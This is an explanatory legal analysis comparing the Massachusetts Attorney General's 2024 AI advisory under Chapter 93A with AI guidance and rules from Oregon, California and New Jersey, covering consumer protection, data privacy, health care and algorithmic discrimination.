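# The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 AI advisory compared with other state attorneys general on AI

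## What did the Massachusetts advisory say, and what legal force does it have?

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, whose office investigates and sues companies on the public's behalf. Since 2024, several attorneys general have told companies that laws written long before artificial intelligence (AI) apply to it. Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts published the first such guidance for businesses on 16 April 2024. Oregon, New Jersey and California issued their own between December 2024 and January 2025, and Texas reached a settlement with a medical AI company in September 2024.

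The Massachusetts attorney general has broad power to sue. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, held in *Attorney General v. Town of Milton* (2025) that she can sue to enforce a state law even if that law doesn't mention her. The case was a dispute over local zoning.

### Statute, regulation and guidance

The Massachusetts attorney general's main tool against companies is the state's consumer protection act, Chapter 93A. Every state has a similar statute that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and that its attorney general can enforce, though the names and wording differ. The core of Chapter 93A is section 2, *Unfair practices; legislative intent; rules and regulations*, which declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce unlawful.

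The legislature defined neither "unfair" nor "deceptive". It told courts to look to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts interpret a similar federal ban. MCLE's *Ch. 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a practitioners' handbook, explains that Massachusetts judges treat those interpretations as nonbinding guidance. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Klairmont v. Gainsboro Rest., Inc* (2013) gives the tests for both terms. A practice can be deceptive if it could reasonably have caused a person to act differently. To decide whether it is unfair, judges ask whether it comes close to an established concept of unfairness, whether it is unethical or oppressive, and whether it causes consumers substantial injury.

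Section 4, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Actions by attorney general; notice; venue; injunctions*, sets out the consequences of a violation. The attorney general must normally give a company five days' notice and a chance to confer before suing. A court can then order the company to stop the practice and return what customers lost. It can add a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation and the state's reasonable costs of investigating and suing, but only if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law.

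The legislature also let the attorney general write regulations that interpret the ban. A regulation binds companies once the office completes a formal procedure, which includes filing a notice and a statement of the effect on small businesses. Guidance, a published statement of how an office reads the law, creates no new duty and does not bind a court. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made this distinction in its *Enforcement Notice* series on handgun sales, where it told dealers that "only the regulations themselves have the force of law."

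In *Attorney General v. Town of Milton*, the court declared the state housing agency's detailed, mandatory zoning "guidelines" ineffective because the agency had issued them without the required filings. An AI advisory that went beyond existing law would be open to the same challenge. The outcome would be uncertain, since the Massachusetts Legislature excluded "advisory rulings" from its definition of a regulation, and no court appears to have decided whether that exclusion covers this advisory. Either way, the advisory cannot bind anyone by itself, and its force comes from the statutes and regulations it cites.

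### Whom it covers, and the "black box"

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office addressed its *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* to developers, suppliers and users of AI. These are the companies that build AI systems, the companies that sell them, and the businesses that use them on customers, workers or applicants.

The attorney general's office defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. It took the definition from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, one of the federal documents cited in the advisory that the federal government has since withdrawn. The office added generative AI, and the advisory's opening line also covers "algorithmic decision-making systems", so a company probably gains nothing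 by calling its product a scoring formula.

The advisory's central argument is that the "novelty, complexity and claimed inscrutability" of AI do not put it beyond the reach of Chapter 93A. This answers a defence that AI companies might raise, that nobody can fully explain what these systems do. The office wrote that developers and suppliers promise their products are accurate and fair while also calling them a "black box", and go on selling them "knowing these shortfalls". Consumers often cannot see that a company is using AI and have no means of testing it.

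It had precedent for this in *Nei v. Burley* (1983), where the Supreme Judicial Court described the chapter as meant "to grow and change with the times". The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *940 CMR 3.00* (2014), the general consumer protection rules on which most of the advisory rests, also define a "product" to include intangible goods and services. Software easily fits that definition.

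### The six practices

The office then listed six practices that it considers unfair or deceptive, each with a regulation behind it.

| Practice | Rule cited (940 CMR) | The office's example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely advertising an AI system's quality, value or usability | 3.02(2) | A supplier claims a function that the system lacks |
| Supplying a system that is defective, unusable or impractical for the advertised purpose | 3.02(4)(d) | Suppliers must ensure that a system performs as intended |
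| Misrepresenting a system's reliability, manner of performance, safety or condition | 3.05(1) | A "fully automated" system relies on human workers; a supplier makes untested claims of accuracy or freedom from bias |
| Offering or using a system in breach of warranty | 3.01, 3.08(2) | A system copes with the test environment but not with the real world |
| Misrepresenting audio or video of a person to obtain a transaction or personal information | 3.05(1) | Deepfakes, voice cloning and chatbots used for fraud |
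| Breaking Massachusetts laws that protect public health, safety or welfare | 3.16(3) | None |

Of the six, misrepresentation has the strongest support in the rules. Rule 3.05(1) forbids any claim about a product, including by omission, that tends to deceive buyers in a material respect, and it covers claims about reliability and safety. It applies regardless of what the seller understood about the product. The office's examples go somewhat beyond plain falsehood, because they include "untested and unverified" claims that a system is as accurate as a human, is free from bias or complies with the law. On that reading, a vendor that calls its hiring software unbiased without checking is already in breach, even if a later test would have supported the claim.

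The legal basis for the false advertising claim is nearly as secure. Rule 3.02(2) covers advertisements that create a false impression of quality, value or usability. But the rule sits among provisions against bait advertising, in which a seller lures buyers with one product to switch them to another, and a defendant could ask a court to interpret it in that context.

That problem is much worse for defective systems. Rule 3.02(4) forbids a seller from backing out of a sale in order to sell the customer something else. Paragraph (d), which the office cites, merely lists delivering a defective product as one sign that the first sale was a ploy. It does not make delivering one unlawful in itself.

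The office cites better authority alongside the rule, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *American Shooting Sports Council, Inc. v. Attorney General* (1999). The court rejected gun sellers' argument that the attorney general could regulate only how companies market products. It reasoned that a sale is unfair or deceptive if the product behaves in a "deviantly unsafe or unexpected way" in ordinary use, especially if the average user could not detect the flaw. The court gave the example of a power lawnmower, whose buyers know it has dangers and can heed a warning about them but do not expect it to blow up.

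Many AI failures are hidden from the buyer in this way. But the court's test was what a buyer reasonably expects of similar products, and the office's comment that suppliers must ensure a system "performs as intended" sets a stricter standard. If a seller clearly says that its chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong, those errors seem more like the ordinary hazards of a mower than like the explosion.

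Warranty law fills part of the gap. Under rule 3.08(2), failing to honour a warranty is itself unfair and deceptive, and rule 3.01 includes warranties that the law implies without any promise from the seller. Goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes, and also for a buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. The office's summary omits the reliance condition, which could matter when a bank with its own engineers chooses the system. The implied-warranty passage also refers to "goods", so a company that sells online access to a model may dispute that it applies.

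Rule 3.05(1) may not cover some scams that use deepfakes or cloned voices. The rule concerns claims about a product, and a scammer who imitates a bank officer to collect account details may not be selling one. The case would then depend on the general ban in section 2. The office also quoted a 2023 FTC blog post on the federal ban, which can apply to those who make or sell a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its only purpose.

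### Other laws, by way of Chapter 93A

The remaining practice is breaking other protective laws. Read literally, rule 3.16(3) would turn many breaches of unrelated laws into consumer protection cases under Chapter 93A, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court declined to read it that way in *Klairmont*. A student had died after falling down a cellar staircase in a Boston bar. The owners had built the stairs without permits and had knowingly violated the building code for more than twenty years. The court found them liable under Chapter 93A because their conduct was itself unfair.

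The court then held that the law the company broke must be meant to protect consumers, and that the conduct behind the breach must be unfair or deceptive and take place in trade or commerce. Negligence alone is not enough, and the judges added that "very few" building code violations would qualify. Campbell's office listed the practice without these limits, and its quotation from the rule ends before the words about protecting consumers.

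Chapter 93H, the state's data security law, expressly provides for enforcement under Chapter 93A, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Developers, suppliers and users must safeguard the personal information in their AI systems and give the notices the law requires after a breach.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, whether directly or through a close proxy. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without the justification the law requires, regardless of intent. The Attorney General's office reads Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law, to cover AI decisions with a discriminatory "purpose or effect". It relies on *Lopez v. Commonwealth* (2012), where the Supreme Judicial Court held that the statute covers practices "fair in form,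 but discriminatory in operation".

The advisory is loosely worded where it describes algorithms that use discriminatory inputs *and* produce discriminatory results. The press release of the same day, which the National Consumer Law Center (2024) republished, uses "and/or" instead. Only the press release plainly covers a tool whose inputs look neutral but whose results harm one group more, the typical disparate impact case. The advisory gives its version as an example, though, so the office probably did not mean to exclude such tools.

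Rule 3.16(4) makes a violation of the FTC Act a violation of Chapter 93A as well. State attorneys general can also enforce some federal laws directly. The office gave the example of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants accurate and specific reasons. Citing a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the office wrote that this duty also applies when an AI model assesses the applicant. A lender that cannot find out why its model rejected someone therefore cannot write a lawful notice, and the model's opacity is no excuse. Campbell's office later reached a settlement over AI lending with the student lender Earnest.

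The office describes some violations more firmly than others. The advisory says the six listed practices "are" unfair and deceptive, but that a breach of federal consumer law "may be" a violation and discrimination "may constitute" one. The press release says even the six practices "may be considered" unfair and deceptive, and the law blog Regulatory Oversight, in *Massachusetts AG Issues Advisory on AI and Consumer Protection Laws* (2024), hedged further with "allegedly may be considered". For most of the list, "may be" is more accurate. Under *Klairmont*, whether a particular act is unfair is a question of fact that depends on the circumstances of each case, so a guidance document cannot settle it in advance.

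### Does it add anything?

Some lawyers saw little new in the advisory. *Massachusetts AG Says Consumer Protection, Civil Rights, and Data Privacy Laws Apply*, in the National Law Review, found "not much surprising here" because the White House and the FTC had already raised many of the same issues, though it considered the clarification helpful. The criticism is fair as a description of the law. The advisory could hardly have added duties, because guidance that did so would face the same legal problem that defeated the zoning guidelines.

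The advisory, which Campbell called an "important notice", can weaken a company's claim that it didn't know its practice was unlawful. This matters because penalties under section 4 depend on whether the company knew or should have known. A vendor that has kept advertising an unchecked system as bias-free since April 2024, for example, will find it harder to plead ignorance. The effect is limited to penalties and the state's costs, since a court can order a company to stop, or to repay its customers, without any finding about what it knew.

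Developers can still cite the complexity of their AI systems as a defence, but only against some charges. It was never a strong defence to a charge of misleading buyers, because rule 3.05(1) depends on the effect of the claim. A developer that promises reliability while admitting it cannot predict its system also creates evidence against itself. Troutman Pepper, in *Massachusetts Issues Advisory Opinion With Implications for Private Equity Firms*, therefore advised developers to make sure their systems work as claimed, particularly where they do not know or control how the AI produces its results. But a developer that claimed little, tested carefully and still missed a rare failure has a real argument against a charge of unfairness, because negligence alone does not violate Chapter 93A. That argument would be weaker against a warranty claim, which depends on the product's fitness, not the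 seller's diligence.

Business groups raised little public objection at the time. Jim Rooney, head of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, said he was pleased to have guidance and stressed that companies need to apply the law "in a predictable fashion". His statement appeared in Campbell's press release alongside endorsements from unions and civil rights lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what businesses in general thought. Law firms mostly told clients to treat the advisory as a warning. Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence* called that its central purpose, and Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024) pointed to the broad powers that attorneys general draw from "loosely defined legal terms". In *As state leans in on artificial intelligence*, News From The States contrasted Campbell's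 "yellow flag" with the executive branch's enthusiasm for the technology.

The office wrote in 2024 that it expected to amend or expand the advisory as AI and the law changed, but it does not appear to have done so. Nor does it seem to have turned the list into a regulation. It did regulate hidden fees, with binding rules defining unfair and deceptive practices that took effect on 2 September 2025 (Ryan and Bodurtha, 2025, *New Mass. 'Junk Fee' Regs Will Be Felt Across Industries*). The legislature has been more active. In August 2026 its members were seeking the strictest state-level AI safeguards in the country, Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, and in October they were still considering new AI and data privacy bills (Smith, 2026, *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*).

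## How do Oregon and California differ from Massachusetts on product claims, product quality and personal data?

Oregon and California issued guidance on AI within nine months of Massachusetts. Oregon Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum published *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's...* on 24 December 2024, shortly before leaving office. California's Rob Bonta issued two advisories on 13 January 2025, one for businesses in general and one for health care. All three offices hold that the novelty of AI does not exempt it from existing law, and their guidance differs mostly because the states' statutes differ.

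No office appears to have withdrawn its guidance. Oregon's was still on the state's website in November 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed both California advisories in spring 2026, as *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* and *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare*. It marks them as "enacted", which is misleading because the legislature passed neither.

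Oregon has the loosest definition of AI. In a footnote, Rosenblum declined to define the term precisely and applied it to new products that pass the Turing test, a 1950 test of whether a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's. This description fits chatbots well enough, but it fits poorly with other systems in the same document, such as software that sets prices or screens lease applications. The mismatch probably has little legal effect, because the Oregon statutes she cites apply to conduct regardless of the technology used.

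### Product claims

In all three states, a company faces legal risk if it advertises a function its AI system lacks or misleads people about whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warned against calling a system fully automated when people do some of the work. In Oregon, Rosenblum gave the example of a chatbot that a company falsely presents as human. Bonta's general advisory in California covers both cases.

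The states differ on untested claims. Massachusetts objects to "untested and unverified" claims of accuracy, and California objects to claims made without a basis. The Oregon provision that Rosenblum cites forbids companies from claiming qualities that their products do not have. An untested claim that turns out to be true therefore seems safer in Oregon than in the other two states.

This reflects how the legislature built Oregon's consumer protection act, the Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Massachusetts has a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Oregon's act is mainly a list of specific ones, and its catch-all for other unfair or deceptive conduct applies only where the attorney general has first written a rule. Rosenblum accordingly tied each of her examples to a numbered provision, and several have no counterpart in the Massachusetts advisory:

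- publishing fake product reviews written by AI, or an AI-generated video of a celebrity endorsement that never happened
- sending AI-generated "flash sale" notices when much the same discount is available all year
- charging an unconscionably excessive price for essential goods or services in a declared emergency, even if software set the price automatically
- using an AI-generated voice in robocalls to misstate who is calling or why

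She also wrote that companies that use chatbots to talk to consumers should make sure the answers are accurate, and may be liable if they are not. A developer may also be liable, "under certain circumstances", to consumers it never dealt with. This suggests that a business that buys a chatbot and the company that developed it could both be liable for the same wrong statement.

California's additions come from its broad consumer protection act, the Unfair Competition Law. Reed Smith's *California AG explains how laws may apply to AI in healthcare* notes that the act prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. Bonta could therefore include using a person's voice or likeness without consent, impersonating a real person for money, and impersonating a government official. On elections,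 he cited a 2018 California law against using a bot that hides its artificial identity to influence a vote or sell something. He also warned that AI pricing systems may break competition law even if they harm competition inadvertently.

Bonta goes furthest on suppliers. He wrote that a business may be liable for supplying an AI product if it knows, or should have known, that someone will use the product to break the law. Liability for knowingly helping a wrongdoer is well established, but the "should have known" standard is easier to contest because California courts generally require actual knowledge before they hold one party liable for aiding another. Massachusetts relied on a narrower federal warning about tools "effectively designed to deceive". A general-purpose voice generator might fall outside that warning, yet its supplier might still be liable in California if it had ignored repeated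 reports of fraud.

A practice missing from one state's guidance may still be illegal there. Each office said its list was incomplete or offered it only as examples. A fake review, for instance, would probably be deceptive in Massachusetts too.

### Product quality: a tool that does worse in use than in testing

The following example is hypothetical and comes from none of the three offices. A company sells households an app that reads utility bills and flags overcharges. The app is right 95% of the time in the company's tests, but only 80% of the time in customers' homes, where bills are creased and the light is poor. The company has never published an accuracy figure and has said nothing false.

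Massachusetts would probably rely on warranty law, under which the company's good faith is no defence. The app closely matches the example of a breach given by the state's Attorney General's Office: a system that works in testing but not in the real world.

A court would have to decide whether a score of 80% is good enough for reading bills, and the company could reply that customers can check each flagged charge against the paper bill. The drop from 95% to 80% doesn't settle that question, because an app that scored 80% in both settings would be just as useful to customers. The drop is better evidence of what the company should have found out before it sold the app.

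Oregon's statute forbids a seller to stay silent about a "known material defect" when it delivers a product, so a violation depends on what the company knew and whether it disclosed it. Rosenblum applied this to a developer that "knows or has reason to know" that its product regularly produces false or misleading information. On launch day the company knows only its test results, so it has probably broken no rule, unless an error rate of one in twenty already counts as "regularly". Once the company learns the true rate from complaints or usage logs, each further sale without a warning is risky.

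The words "has reason to know" are Rosenblum's, while the provision she cites refers only to a known defect. A company that avoided measuring its app in use would violate the law as she reads it, but could argue in court that it knew of no defect to disclose. The act also covers mainly goods and services that people buy for personal or household use, so it applies to the bill-reading app but might not apply to a similar tool sold only to accounting firms.

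Under California's general advisory, using AI may be unfair if its negative effects outweigh its utility. The app would probably pass this test. A wrong flag wastes some of a customer's time on the phone, a missed overcharge leaves the customer no worse off, and four answers in five are right. If a utility used the same software to decide which households to disconnect, the error rate would be the same, but the errors would do far more harm and the use would be much harder to defend.

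The company could also contest the test for unfairness, because California's appeal courts disagree about which one applies in consumer cases. Some weigh the practice's harm against its utility, while others require the claim to be tied to a policy expressed in a specific law. The second approach would favour the company, since no statute seems to set an accuracy standard for apps that read bills.

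The cheapest remedy therefore varies by state. In Oregon, a clear notice that the app misreads about one bill in five would largely meet the duty to disclose. It would also help in California, because warned customers can protect themselves. In Massachusetts, the notice might not be enough, because the attorney general's office also expects the product to work.

### Personal data

Massachusetts has the narrowest data rules of the three states, covering only security and breach notices. Its data security law defines personal information as a name combined with something like a Social Security or bank account number, so it doesn't cover most of the text and images used to train AI. The law also does little to limit how a company uses data it keeps secure.

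Oregon has similar security and breach rules, but its Consumer Privacy Act also governs how companies use personal data. Rosenblum reads it to mean that a developer that trains AI on personal data must say so in a clear privacy notice and get explicit consent first if the data is sensitive, such as information about health or race. A developer that buys a dataset may take on the same duties as the company that collected it. A company that wants to train AI on data it already holds must obtain "affirmative consent for any new or secondary uses", and rewriting its privacy policy is not enough.

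The statute is somewhat less strict on that last point. It requires consent for purposes that are not reasonably necessary for, and compatible with, those the company originally disclosed. Rosenblum appears to assume that training AI is always a new purpose, but a bank that trained a fraud detector on its own transaction records could reasonably disagree. The act also excludes much information that is lawfully public. This limits how far it applies to models trained on text and images from the open web, although she cited training on "billions of words, images and other content" as a reason the act matters.

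People can withdraw consent, and the company must then stop processing their data within 15 days. This is straightforward with a customer database but harder with a trained model, because what the model learned from one person's data is spread throughout it and can't simply be deleted. Rosenblum did not say whether the company would have to retrain the model or take it out of service. Her only guidance on deletion requests was that companies "must consider how to respect" people's rights when they use AI.

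Two of Oregon's rules apply to the use of AI as well as its training. Consumers can opt out of profiling, the automated analysis of personal data, when it is used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, education or lending. Companies must complete a data protection assessment before such profiling and before any other processing that carries a heightened risk of harm. Rosenblum says feeding consumer data into generative AI models "likely poses heightened risks", so many businesses would routinely need an assessment. The Massachusetts advisory contains neither rule. A company that Oregon's privacy act does not cover can still violate the state's consumer protection act by breaking its published promises about data.

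California has several overlapping laws on personal data. One of them, the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets people find out what data a company holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and stop its sale. The legislature confirmed in 2024 that the act covers personal information in AI systems that can reproduce it. Oregon's guidance doesn't address this. For sensitive data, California mostly lets people limit how a company uses it, while Oregon requires the company to get their permission first. California's privacy agency adopted detailed rules on automated decisions only in 2025, after the advisories.

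Other California statutes protect medical records, student data and private communications. The communications law, which dates from 1967, restricts wiretapping and secret recording, so a company could violate it by recording customers' conversations with a chatbot and reusing them for training. The state constitution also contains a right to privacy. California's Supreme Court held in 1994 that people can assert this right against private organisations as well as the government, but they must show a serious invasion of privacy. The right is therefore broader than anything in the other two states' guidance, and its application is harder to predict.

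### Health care

Bonta's second advisory has no equivalent in Massachusetts or Oregon. Rosenblum mentioned AI that recommends diagnoses from patient records, but only as an example of the technology's promise. Bonta wrote that only licensed humans may practise medicine in California and that they cannot delegate it to AI. Doctors may use software as an aid. If the software makes the treatment decision, or a company uses it to override the doctor, Bonta's office says this may breach the licensing laws and the state's ban on corporations practising medicine.

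The advisory applies old law to a new situation, and the boundary is unclear. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day with a glance has formally made each decision, but the software has done most of the analysis. The advisory does not specify how much review is enough. Reed Smith called the office's view "expansive", and according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025), the two documents show a "willingness to push the limits" of existing law.

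The limits on health insurers are firmer because the legislature wrote them specifically for AI. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers software that insurers use to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on group data. An insurer can apparently let software approve a request without human review, since the ban covers only decisions against the patient.

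### California's new AI statutes and the courts

SB 1120 is one of several AI statutes from 2024 that Bonta listed beside the older laws, although both advisories have "existing" law in their titles. The main ones in the general advisory are these:

| Statute | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Developers publish summaries of the data used to train generative AI |
| SB 942 | Large providers of generative AI mark its output and offer a free detection tool |
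| AB 2905 | Robocalls disclose an AI-generated voice |
| AB 2602, AB 1836 | Performers, or the estates of dead ones, get more control over digital replicas |
| AB 2355 | Political advertisements disclose the use of AI |
| AB 2655 | Large platforms remove or label deceptive election content |

These laws impose new duties on companies, so a court can strike one down without affecting the older statutes. AB 2655 appears to be the only one in the table that a court has blocked. Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars enforcement only against X Corp. and Rumble, the two platforms that sued. But Mendez also declared that applying the law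 to any provider of an interactive computer service would violate Section 230, so the state would be very unlikely to win against another platform in his court.

On 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2839, which let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue over it. One of the plaintiffs, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to and was too vague. He rejected the state's comparison with fraud because AB 2839 did not require anyone to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury.

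That reasoning poses little threat to the three states' product-claim rules, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, reports on its case page *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that California appealed in September 2025 and that the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

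AB 2013 has survived so far. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to cover 12 topics, including the sources of their data and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case, and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*). An appeal court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

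The statute contains no penalty of its own. Popular AI found that a legislative committee expected it would likely be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's justice department had asked for money from that law's fund to enforce it. If xAI loses, California will probably enforce this recent AI law through the Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection act that is decades older than the technology.

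## How far does each state's anti-discrimination law reach automated decisions?

The Massachusetts, Oregon and California documents each cover several statutes, while New Jersey's covers only the state's Law Against Discrimination, in much greater depth. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, which is part of the attorney general's office and enforces the law, published *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* in January 2025. The law applies to employers, landlords, lenders, contractors and places open to the public, such as shops.

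The guidance covers any "automated decision-making tool", meaning any technology that automates all or part of a human decision, from a simple decision tree to generative AI. The division cited a 2024 Rutgers University survey in which 63% of New Jersey employers said they used at least one such tool to recruit or hire, and 47% agreed that AI hiring tools might lead to unfair outcomes.

### How bias gets into a tool

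The division traces bias to a tool's design, training and deployment. A developer can introduce bias by choosing the wrong thing for the tool to predict. Bias can also come from training data that leaves some groups out or reflects past discrimination. After launch, a business may use the tool for a job it was not built for, or retrain it on its own biased decisions, which makes the bias worse.

One of the division's examples of a design problem is the software the Internal Revenue Service used to choose people for tax audits. The first version predicted how likely a person was to have misreported their taxes, and it selected a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income people. A redesigned version predicted how much tax a person had failed to report, which is also a reasonable thing for a tax agency to want to know, and it selected more non-Black people and more people with higher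 incomes.

### Three ways to break the law

In New Jersey, a landlord commits disparate treatment by running only Black applicants through a screening algorithm. Setting the software to exclude people who pay with housing vouchers is also disparate treatment, because state law protects tenants' lawful sources of income.

The division's example of a close proxy is a landlord whose software selects applicants who have an individual taxpayer identification number instead of a Social Security number. Only certain immigrants can get the taxpayer number, and the landlord wants immigrant tenants because he expects them to complain less about defects. The software never considers national origin, but the number is so closely tied to it that the landlord is discriminating by national origin. The division does not say how close a proxy must be. A postcode, which people of every race share, would probably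 fit better under disparate impact.

A company can also break the law by failing to accommodate someone's disability, religion, pregnancy or breastfeeding. The division describes a typing test that cannot measure typing on a non-traditional keyboard, and so misjudges an applicant who uses one because of a disability. The employer must offer an alternative if it knew or should have known of the need, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. This claim doesn't require statistics, because a tool with equal pass rates for every group could still be unlawful for an applicant it cannot assess.

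Disparate impact, which requires no intent, is the theory most likely to catch an ordinary commercial tool.

### The disparate impact test, step by step

A CV-screening tool might pass 30% of male applicants and 18% of female applicants. These numbers are hypothetical and do not come from New Jersey's guidance.

Women pass at a rate of 18% and men at 30%, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of a disparate impact. The number of applicants also matters. If 50 men and 50 women applied, 15 men and 9 women passed, and chance could easily explain the gap. If 500 of each applied, 150 men and 90 women passed, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

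**Does the tool serve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest?** The employer now has to justify the tool, which in employment cases means showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Saving recruiters' time would probably not be enough, because a tool that rejected CVs at random would save just as much. The employer needs evidence that people who score well go on to do the job well.

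Even a justified tool is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. Suppose the developer also offers a version that ignores career breaks, passes 28% of men and 24% of women, and predicts performance almost as well. Women's pass rate would rise to 86% of men's, and the employer would struggle to defend the original version. The employer could not instead give women a lower pass mark, because that would be disparate treatment.

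The division wrote that a company's record of testing for bias and evaluating alternatives may count as evidence on this last question. An employer that compared both versions before launch can use the results to explain its choice. Without any testing, it has little evidence to rebut the applicant's expert. But testing is not a defence in itself, and the records become the applicant's best evidence if they show that the employer saw the gap, had the better version available and used the original anyway.

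### New Jersey's binding rules

When the guidance appeared, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights had only proposed a regulation containing this test (56 N.J.R. 969(a), June 2024). It adopted the final version, *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in November 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 December. They are binding and incorporate the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

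The rules also assign the burden of proof, and each side needs empirical evidence. A job applicant must show the disproportionate effect and, later, a less discriminatory alternative, while a landlord must prove that no such alternative exists. An untested tool is therefore a greater risk for a landlord than for an employer. People can challenge a policy before it takes effect if it is final and evidence shows that it will have a disparate impact. A developer's own test results could support a claim before the tool has rejected anyone.

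The proposal had required an alternative to be "equally effective". The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights removed the phrase after the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the state bar association objected. It explained that New Jersey courts had not adopted the phrase and that an alternative may cost somewhat more or be less efficient. In the hypothetical case, an alternative that works "almost as well" could therefore be enough. Boudjalis (2026), in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, a guide for employers, warns that for this reason a tool validated under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, may not comply in New Jersey. The difference may be smaller than she suggests, because the division found that federal courts do not consistently require equal effectiveness either.

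Three provisions deal specifically with automated tools, all of them in employment:

- A tool that looks for people similar to the current staff may have a disparate impact. At a computer science company staffed mostly by white men, it might mark women down because their CVs list "women's field hockey" and not "football".
- A tool that screens applicants by their schedule must give them a way to request an accommodation, for example if they cannot work on Saturdays for religious reasons.
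- A tool may have a disparate impact if the employer has not adequately tested it before use. Facial analysis software tested mainly on white people without disabilities might misread the expressions of other interviewees.

The general test still applies to tools in housing, lending and other areas. The division maintains that the rules only codify existing law, and this is true of disparate impact itself, which the New Jersey Supreme Court recognised as a theory in 2005. But the accommodation mechanism is more specific than anything in the January guidance and looks closer to a new design requirement. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), also sees signs that the division may focus enforcement on AI hiring tools.

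### The standard in Massachusetts, Oregon and California

The Massachusetts Attorney General's advisory covers discrimination in one paragraph. Under its "purpose or effect" wording, the hiring tool's 30% and 18% pass rates would be enough to raise a discrimination issue. The paragraph does not mention justification or alternatives, but Massachusetts courts let employers defend a practice as a business necessity, so the law is less strict than the advisory suggests.

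Rosenblum's discussion of Oregon's anti-discrimination law is just as short. She gave the example of a mortgage approval system that consistently rejects qualified applicants from certain neighbourhoods or ethnic backgrounds because it learned from biased data, and wrote that the company using it "may violate" the Oregon Equality Act. The example does not depend on intent, which suggests disparate impact, but she did not name that theory or set out a test for it. Oregon's legislature set out a test for housing in a provision she did not cite, which lets a court find a violation without intent after weighing the harm, the business purpose and the available alternatives.

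California has detailed rules, but most of the detail is outside Bonta's advisories. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced regulations on automated employment decisions, effective 1 October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, which preserves the evidence an applicant would need to calculate pass rates. A puzzle or game that reveals a disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry. The regulations do not require bias testing, but whether an employer has done it is relevant in a case, much as in New Jersey. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025) reported that this would increase the pressure on employers to audit their tools.

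California applies a stricter test to organisations that receive state support, which include many hospitals. Under the California Civil Rights Department (2024) regulations, these organisations must prove that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary for a purpose "sufficiently compelling to override" that impact, and that the practice effectively serves the purpose. New Jersey also requires necessity and effectiveness, but it does not require the purpose to outweigh the harm.

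A hospital algorithm that New Jersey's division described shows how the California test could work. The software recommended patients for extra care, and researchers found in 2019 that it used expected medical costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had historically spent less because they had less access to care, so the software underestimated their needs. If the hospital said its aim was to help the sickest patients, that aim would be compelling, but the software served it badly. If the aim was to control spending, the software might have served it well, but a court could easily find that the savings did not justify the harm.

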